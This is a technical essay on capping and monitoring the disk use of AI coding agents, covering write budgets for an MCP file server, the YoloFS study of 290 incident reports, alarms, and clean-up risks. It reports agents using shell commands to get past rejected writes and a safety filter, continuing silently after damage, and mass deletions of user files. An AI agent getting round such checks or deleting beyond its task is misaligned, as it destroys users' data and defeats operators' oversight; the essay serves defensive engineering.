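The MCP filesystem server has no tool for downloading or copying files, so the model normally has to write out everything it saves. This accidentally limits how fast it can fill a disk. At four bytes per token, a response of 16,384 tokens holds about 65 KB, so filling a 10 GB disk would take more than 150,000 responses of that length. The limit disappears if the harness lets the model's code call tools, because a short script can generate a very long text and pass it to `write_file`.

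Cleaning up is difficult because the server has no tool for deleting files. An agent can overwrite a file with empty text, which frees the space but not the inode. Overwriting also needs enough free space for a temporary copy, according to the code in Glama's *write_file*.

A read-only agent still needs a memory limit, because the reading tools can exhaust memory. `read_media_file` collects a file in pieces, joins the pieces into a second copy, and converts that copy to text, which is a third larger. A 300 MB file can take up to 300 + 300 + 400 = 1,000 MB of memory.

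Some other products limit writing only partly. docs.rs' *fs-mcp-rs 1.2.4* describes a different file server with a read-only setting and a maximum size for each write, which doesn't limit the total. The security vendor PolicyLayer suggests a limit of 30 `write_file` calls an hour in *Your Coding Agent Can Delete Any File on Disk*. If a script can call the tool, 30 writes of 100 MB would still store 3 GB an hour. Under the same limit, an agent building a website with 200 small files would need almost seven hours.

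### A write tool with a budget

A better tool would give each task a budget for both bytes and files. Suppose a task may store 50 MB in up to 1,000 files. Each call to the tool would then go through these steps:

1. Resolve the requested path to its real location, following any symbolic links.
2. Check that this location is inside the task's directory, comparing whole directory names.
3. Measure the text in bytes and reject it if it exceeds the maximum file size.
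4. Charge the bytes and one file to the task's remaining budget, or reject the call if either is insufficient.
5. Write the text to a temporary file and rename it.
6. Record the path and size, and tell the agent how much of the budget is left.

If the write fails at step 5, the tool deletes the temporary file and adds the reserved bytes back to the budget. When the agent overwrites a file, the tool subtracts the new version's full size from the budget before writing and adds back the old version's size only after the rename, because both versions are on the disk until then. The agent also needs a delete tool that adds the deleted file's size back to the budget.

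The tool should count whole disk blocks toward its limit instead of exact bytes. It should count directories too, because each one needs an inode. According to its documentation, the MCP server's `create_directory` tool can create several nested directories in one call.

Step 4 has to be atomic, meaning that no other call can read or change the budget while the tool is checking and charging it. Agents often make several tool calls at once. Suppose the whole 50 MB is left and two calls, A and B, each try to write 40 MB:

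| Order | What happens | Budget on record | Data stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the budget and finds enough room | 50 MB | 0 MB |
| 2 | B reads the budget and finds enough room | 50 MB | 0 MB |
| 3 | A sets the budget to 10 MB and writes its file | 10 MB | 40 MB |
| 4 | B sets the budget to 10 MB and writes its file | 10 MB | 80 MB |

The task has stored 30 MB more than its budget, and the record still shows 10 MB left. Ten simultaneous calls could store 400 MB. If checking the budget and deducting from it are one step, as with the token reservations in *Bounded Autonomy*, B gets an error without writing anything.

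This mistake is possible even in a program that runs only one piece of code at a time. The MCP server runs on Node.js, which normally works this way but switches to another call whenever the current one waits, for example for the disk. If the tool looks up an old file's size between checking the budget and updating it, a second call can run in between. A lock inside the program prevents this unless two copies of the server work on the same task. In that case, they need a shared record of the budget, such as a database.

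The MCP server already deals with a similar gap in its path checks. After it approves a path, another program could put a symbolic link there before the write. The server therefore creates a new file only if nothing with that name exists, and replaces an existing file by renaming a new file over it, which doesn't follow links.

### When the agent also has a shell

None of these checks applies if the agent can also run shell commands, because a command can write to the disk without calling the tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the shell provided a way around the rules for the built-in file tools. For example, after the write tool rejected a change, agents made the same change with a shell command.

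Filtering the commands doesn't solve this. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter checked a command's text but missed its effect on files. A filter that blocks the usual command for deleting files won't stop a Python script that deletes them. To enforce the budget, an operator has to remove the shell or set a limit that also covers it, such as a file-system quota.

An agent may turn to the shell because a write has failed. *Resilient Write* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to save a technical report in April 2026. The report contained the beginning of an API key, with the secret part removed, and a safety filter silently rejected it. The agent retried the same text five times, which took about two minutes and several thousand tokens, then used shell commands to write the file in pieces.

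Retries like these could make things worse on a nearly full disk. Suppose 30 KB is free and the agent uses the MCP server to create a 40 KB file. The server writes what fits and returns an error but doesn't delete the incomplete file, so the disk is now full. If the agent tries again under other names, each attempt can leave behind an empty file that uses another inode. Checking the budget before writing avoids this, as long as the disk has at least as much free space as the budget allows.

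Agyemang and colleagues built a write tool that returns different errors for different types of failure, including one for a full disk or an exceeded limit. Each error includes the number of identical retries left, and the tool refuses further attempts when none remain. When they replayed the incident with this tool, the agent needed two write attempts instead of six.

The replay is weak evidence for limiting retries. The agent checked its text for suspicious patterns before writing and removed the part that would have caused the rejection, so it had no reason to keep retrying. The paper also reports that agents corrected themselves 13 times as often with the tool, but that figure is an estimate based partly on a small language model's judgment. A limit on identical retries might also miss an agent that changes the file name each time.

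A tool that protects against lost work can leave files behind. Resilient Write can save a long document in numbered pieces before joining them. While Agyemang and colleagues were using it to write their paper, pieces from an earlier attempt got mixed in with the new ones, and the finished file began with two copies of the opening. The stored pieces need a limit and a clean-up rule too.

### What 290 reports show about file damage

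Zhong and colleagues collected their reports from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 13 agent products, with Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61) the most common. The team excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

The reports include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work while refining the definitions.

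The figures on damage cover the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, leaving out cases where the relevant detail was unknown:

- 44% involved harmful writes, 39% deletions, and 17% leaks or unwanted reads.
- In 42%, the damage reached outside the project the agent was working on.
- In 40%, the user couldn't fully recover what was lost.
- In 68%, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong.

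The 42% shows why a rule that protects only the project folder isn't enough. The damage outside that folder was split fairly evenly among system files, the user's other files and secrets such as passwords.

The 44% mostly covers agents that replaced source code with placeholders, emptied files or overwrote real data with invented data. It doesn't measure excessive writing, and the study has no separate category for filling a disk, which an agent can do without damaging any existing file.

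The sample may also not represent how agents usually fail. About 71% of the reports came from GitHub issues, which favours products with active public issue trackers. A user who loses a whole drive is more likely to post about it than one whose disk slowly fills with build files. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, but harm that nobody notices is rarely reported. Calculating how often agents damage files would also require knowing how many sessions ended safely.

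The labels also involve some judgment. Zhong and colleagues list the harness as a cause in 218 reports, while *The 290-report study of agent filesystem misuse*, on the YoloFS website, gives 226. The difference is too small to change the main findings.

### How YoloFS holds an agent's changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS so that an agent can work freely while the user's files stay unchanged until the user has reviewed the result. Its name comes from "YOLO mode", in which a user lets an agent do anything without asking for permission. YoloFS runs inside the Linux kernel, between the agent and the existing file system, so it also covers shell commands.

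When the agent creates or changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone. For deletions and renames, it only records the change in a journal. The agent sees its changes as if they had already happened, but it has no permission to commit them to the real file system. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and either commits or discards them.

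By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.

The team tested this on 11 small projects in which an ordinary-looking command secretly caused damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script had copied the source folder elsewhere and deleted the original. The user could still discard the changes in all three.

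The changes that YoloFS holds take up real disk space. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, the store and the journal are ordinary files on the existing file system. Space use can grow quickly because YoloFS copies a whole file when the agent opens it to change part of it, and copies it again if the agent does so after a new snapshot. Suppose 20 commands each add one line to a 1 GB file:

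20 × 1 GB = 20 GB of copies, in addition to the original

Deleting the original wouldn't free any space until the user commits. Returning to an earlier snapshot doesn't free space either, because YoloFS keeps the abandoned versions in case the agent or user wants them back. Users can also leave a session open and review it later, and all of this stays on the disk in the meantime.

The journal can grow even if the agent leaves no files behind. Suppose a script creates and deletes a file 1,000 times a second, and each creation or deletion adds a 100-byte journal entry. The journal then grows by 200 KB per second, or about 17 GB a day.

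Zhong and colleagues describe no limit on the size of the store or the journal. An operator would have to set one from outside, for example by putting both on a separate volume, and then test that committing still works. Taking fewer snapshots would reduce the copying but leave the agent fewer points to return to.

The list of changes could still help with runaway writing. If a command for formatting code has created 40,000 files, the agent or the user may notice before running it again. But the list appears only after the command finishes, when the files already take up space, and a script that never stops writing will fill the disk first. YoloFS hardly slows such a script, since its write speed in the team's tests was within 2% of the underlying file system's.

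### What human approval catches

Many agents ask the user before writing a file or running a command. This works best when a single action looks out of place. A user who asked for a spelling correction would probably refuse a request to overwrite a file of passwords.

Asking the user to approve each action works much less well when every action looks reasonable. In a literature review, an agent might ask to save 300 papers of 3 MB each. At five seconds per decision, approving them all takes 25 minutes. No single request shows that the total is 900 MB, and by the fiftieth the user may have stopped reading them.

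Users already face this problem in ordinary work. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of questions in a session. In 31, the approval request didn't give enough detail about what would happen.

YoloFS asks the user fewer questions because it asks about locations instead of commands. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, with nearly the same success rate. YoloFS did not ask for permission to work inside the project, which is sensible when the user can undo the changes. But an agent could fill the disk from inside the project without triggering a question.

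The labels on MCP tools have a similar gap. The filesystem server labels each tool as read-only or not, and labels writing tools by whether they may destroy data and whether repeating a call is safe. Clients can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for approval. Because `create_directory` doesn't destroy anything, a client that asks only about destructive tools would let an agent create any number of directories.

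Approval would be more useful if it applied to the total storage an agent used. An agent could start with 500 MB and ask for another 500 MB each time it ran out. Each request would show how many files the agent had saved and which folders were largest. The literature review would need one approval, while an agent that tried to write 100 GB would need 199, and the user would probably stop it long before then.

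The operator should still set a maximum that users can't raise, since some people approve everything. Agents that run overnight also need a default, since nobody is there to answer. YoloFS denies access if the user doesn't respond in time, and a request for more storage could be denied the same way.

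## Monitoring disk use and stopping a runaway agent

A storage budget covers only one agent, but a disk usually holds files from several agents and other services. Operators therefore need to monitor total disk use while the agents run, so that a person or a program can step in before the disk fills.

The usual monitoring tools for agents don't measure disk traffic, so the operator has to measure it on the machine itself. According to Vaughan, Codex can export records of its model requests, tool approvals and tool results, but not of its disk traffic, and commercial products that connect to Codex have the same gap.

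### What to measure

Free bytes and free inodes show how close a volume is to failing. Each needs its own alarm, because either can run out first. Growth per task shows which agent is filling the disk.

The write rate counts everything written, including data that a program deletes a moment later. A high rate from an idle agent is a particularly good warning sign. Vaughan suggests a separate limit of 1 MB a minute for an idle Codex. The MacBook Air that wrote 207 MB a minute while Codex was mostly idle would have exceeded that limit by a factor of about 200.

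Drives also record health data, called SMART data, which usually includes the total amount written. Two readings a week apart give the average daily rate. If a drive rated for 600 TB has taken 150 TB and takes another 0.5 TB a day, it reaches its rating in (600 − 150) ÷ 0.5 = 900 days.

### Time to full

The most useful number for an alarm is how long the disk will last:

Time to full = free space ÷ net growth rate

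Net growth is the data written minus the data deleted. With 200 GB free and net growth of 50 MB per second, this gives:

200,000 MB ÷ 50 MB per second = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

A 2 TB disk that is 90% full has 200 GB left. If an agent writes 50 MB per second, an alarm set at 90% gives the operator 67 minutes before the disk fills. That is enough during office hours, but probably not at three in the morning. At 500 MB per second, the operator has less than seven minutes. If disk use grows by only 1 GB a day, the alarm goes off more than six months before the disk fills, and people learn to ignore it.

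Robust Perception's *reduce noise from disk space alerts* instead recommends basing the alarm on when the disk is predicted to fill. Its rule for Prometheus, a monitoring system, fits a straight line to the last hour of free space and extends it by four hours. If the predicted free space stays below zero for five minutes, Prometheus sends an alert. Prometheus Operator's *Node Filesystem Space Filling Up* describes a similar rule, with a warning when the disk is predicted to fill within 24 hours and a critical alert when it is predicted to fill within four. srerun's *HostInodesWillFillIn24Hours* applies the same method to inodes.

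These rules suit servers that fill over many hours. An hour of history makes them slow to detect a runaway agent. Suppose disk use has been flat for an hour when an agent starts writing, with 200 GB free. At first, most of the history is still flat, so the fitted line barely slopes:

| Write rate | Prediction falls below zero | Alert, after the five-minute wait | Disk full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MB per second | 19 minutes | 24 minutes | 67 minutes |
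| 500 MB per second | 5.5 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 6.7 minutes |

In the second case, the alert comes almost four minutes after the disk is full.

A shorter history allows faster detection but causes more false alarms. An agent that unpacks a large archive and then deletes it looks like a runaway for a minute or so. Even the standard rule can raise a false alarm when files are written and cleaned up in a regular cycle, according to Prometheus Operator.

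An operator can set two disk-space alarms, a slow one that alerts a person and a fast one that triggers a program. When each alarm goes off, the remaining free space must at least equal the write rate multiplied by the reaction time. At 500 MB per second, that is 450 GB for a person who takes 15 minutes to respond and 10 GB for a program that acts within 20 seconds.

### Measurements that mislead

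Adding up file sizes can overstate how much space a folder uses. Apple's file system can make copies that share the same storage until one of them changes, and `du`, the usual command for measuring folders, counts each copy in full. The iOS developer at skarol.dev deleted a folder that `du` reported as 3 GB and freed about 90 MB. She now judges every clean-up by the change in free space.

Adding up file sizes can also understate disk use, because it misses deleted files that a program still has open. If the disk is much fuller than that total, the operator should list the open files and restart the program responsible.

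Free space is also misleading if the monitor checks the wrong volume. On a modern Mac, the top-level volume holds only the operating system. The developer's top-level volume showed 5.2 GB free on a day when the volume with her files was 99% full. Free inode counts are no use on CephFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines, because it always reports zero. APPUiO's *Monitor PVC Disk Usage* therefore excludes CephFS from the inode alarm.

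None of these checks would have caught the Codex log, which stayed small while Codex constantly rewrote it. Only the write rate or the drive's own record shows such rewriting.

### Tying each write to a task

Suppose a disk is nearly full and four tasks have files on it:

| Task | Stored now | Net growth | Write rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 GB | None | None |
| B | 8 GB | 40 MB per second | 40 MB per second |
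| C | 1 GB | None | 20 MB per second |
| D | 0.1 GB | None | None, its last write failed |

Only task D has reported an error, so an operator without these figures would investigate D first, even though D needs no action. Stopping B keeps the disk from filling, deleting A's files frees the most space, and stopping C reduces wear on the drive. Without attribution, an attacker can also fill the disk almost completely and leave the next user to be blamed, as in the AgentDoS study.

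On Linux, the operator can get these figures by giving each task its own project ID, which tracks how much the task stores, and its own cgroup, which tracks how much it writes. With a cgroup for every shell command, as in the AgentCgroup system, the operator could also tell which command wrote the data. Zheng and colleagues record only each command's duration and peak memory, but their program could also save the kernel's count of bytes written before it removes the cgroup, which erases the count.

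The records should also name the user and remain after the task ends, since the files often do. The operator has to attribute Docker's logs separately, because they don't count towards the task's cgroup.

### A tripwire for a dozen agents

Even a very simple monitor can provide useful information. PHP Boy Scout's *They share a disk* (2026) is a developer's account of running up to a dozen agent sessions at once on one machine. The developer had once spent an hour tracing unfamiliar changes in a project and wanted to know whether the sessions were interfering with each other.

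The tripwire first recorded the state of every project folder. When a folder with no uncommitted changes gained some, the tripwire printed one line naming the project and branch. It reported each folder only once, because the developer expected that someone would eventually mute a constant stream of messages.

In about a week, it reported five projects. In each, an agent was doing its assigned work. The developer couldn't match some other deletions and renames to any session, and eventually realised they came from tidying the folders by hand.

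The tripwire didn't measure disk space, identify who had made a change or stop anything. The same design would work for storage, for example by sending one message when a task's folder passes 5 GB. The message would have to name the task, and the records would also have to include changes people made themselves.

It also ran inside one of the agent sessions and stopped when that session ended. A disk monitor should run separately from the agents, or a crash could stop both. The developer kept one preventive rule, giving each outside task its own worktree, but finished worktrees piled up and other sessions had to spend time removing them.

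### From a warning to deletion

Once a monitor has found the task responsible, the operator can respond in several ways, from mild to severe:

| Response | Effect on the disk | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the user or the agent | None by itself | Nobody acts in time, or the agent deletes the wrong files to make room |
| Refuse new writes | Use stops growing | Half-written files and confusing errors |
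| Pause the task | Use stops growing | Network connections time out, and the task may never resume |
| Kill the task | Use stops growing, and deleted files held open are freed | The agent loses its work in progress and leaves temporary files |
| Delete the task's files | Space becomes free | The user loses files permanently |

For Codex, Vaughan proposes warning the user on screen at 80% of a storage budget, reminding the model at 95%, and pausing at 100% while the user decides what to do. These steps work when disk use grows slowly. But he suggests measuring every 30 seconds, and an agent writing 50 MB per second adds 1.5 GB in that time. With his example budget of 4 GB, such an agent could pass all three thresholds between two measurements.

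Pausing is often the best automatic response because it is easy to undo. On Linux, one setting freezes every process in a cgroup and all its subgroups, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*. The agent keeps its memory and conversation while a person looks at what it has written. However, a frozen task still occupies disk space and memory, and it may keep writing briefly before the freeze takes effect.

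A similar setting kills every process in the group, including any that start during the kill. Without it, a program that keeps launching copies of itself, as The AI Scientist's program did, could start new ones faster than an operator could stop them. If the agent program runs outside the group, the operator can kill a runaway command without losing the conversation.

Claude Code automatically kills a background command if its output exceeds 5 GB and gives the reason in an error message, according to Anthropic's *interactive mode*. The limit covers the output that Claude Code saves, so it probably doesn't count other files the command creates. It also applies to each command separately, so ten commands could leave nearly 50 GB of output.

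Claude Code's time limit does not reliably stop a runaway command, because a command that reaches the limit normally moves to the background and continues. Background commands have no time limit when a person is working in a local session, but Claude Code does stop them at a limit in unattended sessions.

### The hazards of automatic clean-up

Only deletion frees much space, but an agent can delete the wrong files quickly. In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live Windows project in 103 seconds.

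Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, describes the agent's task as refreshing a mirror, a second copy of the project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls it rebuilding a testing environment. The developer had not asked the agent to free disk space, but the case is still relevant to clean-up because the damage happened when the agent tried to remove an outdated copy, which is also what a clean-up program does.

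The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another location. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there. The log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror. The script also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere.

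The only source for these figures is a Reddit post by the developer that has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. If the figures are right, the script deleted about 540 files a second, too fast for anyone to read an alert and stop it in time to save most of the project. Listing the files' real locations before deleting anything would have shown that 87% of them were outside the mirror.

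In August 2026, Sebastien Guillemot wanted an agent to clear away what other agents had left behind, but he lost 700 GB of data, according to PCWPlus' *Egy AI-ügynök törölt 700 GB-nyi fontos adatot*. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a variable collision, where a script used one name for two different things. The agent was testing protections against wrongful deletion at the time.

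An operator can avoid most of this risk by using a fixed program to delete each task's directory when the task ends, instead of having an agent write a new deletion script each time. The program can run under an account that has no permission to delete anything else, and it should remove links without following them. If each task has its own small volume, the program can delete the whole volume instead of searching through folders.

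The clean-up routine at skarol.dev runs when the developer removes a worktree, because that is when she knows what belonged to it. She names each simulated phone after its worktree, and the clean-up agent checks for uncommitted changes before it starts.

The program should stop a task's processes before deleting its folder. In *Lancetta how-to #6*, a newsletter for a Mac tool he sells to users of coding agents, Fazioli (2026) describes a computer with 28 leftover processes holding 2.68 GB of memory. Most served folders that no longer existed, and the information needed to shut them down had disappeared with the folders.

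His tool lists unused folders before moving them to the Trash, so the user can restore them. This is much safer than deleting them immediately, but it frees no space until somebody empties the Trash. On a nearly full disk, the operator may have to choose between keeping the folders recoverable and keeping the service running.

### Why monitoring still needs hard limits

A monitor reacts only after a problem has begun. Kubernetes, for example, evicts a pod after it has exceeded its limit. Memory can run out faster than disk space, and Zheng and colleagues estimate that a monitoring program outside the kernel needs tens of milliseconds to react. By then, a burst of memory use may already have forced the kernel to act.

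The monitor can also crash, lose its network connection or fail because the disk is full. A quota still works in all these cases. But only monitoring can detect drive wear or warn that a thousand users, each within their allowance, will together fill the disk next week.

Monitoring also creates files, which need a limit too. Linux's audit service, which records security events such as access to files, has a setting for what to do when disk space runs low. The options listed on man.cx range from ignoring the problem to halting the machine. Some high-security sites choose to halt rather than run without a record. A similar setting shuts the machine down when the audit log's partition is full, according to Tenable's *CIS Debian Linux 11 v1.0.0 L2 Server.audit*. An agent that triggers enough audit records could then stop the whole machine without filling its own directory.

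Deleting the oldest records avoids the shutdown, but an attacker can then erase the evidence by flooding the log. The operator can reduce both risks by capping the size of the detailed log and sending totals for each task to another machine. If each record takes 100 bytes, logging 1,000 file creations a second produces 8.6 GB a day, while recording the totals of 18 tasks every ten seconds produces about 16 MB a day.
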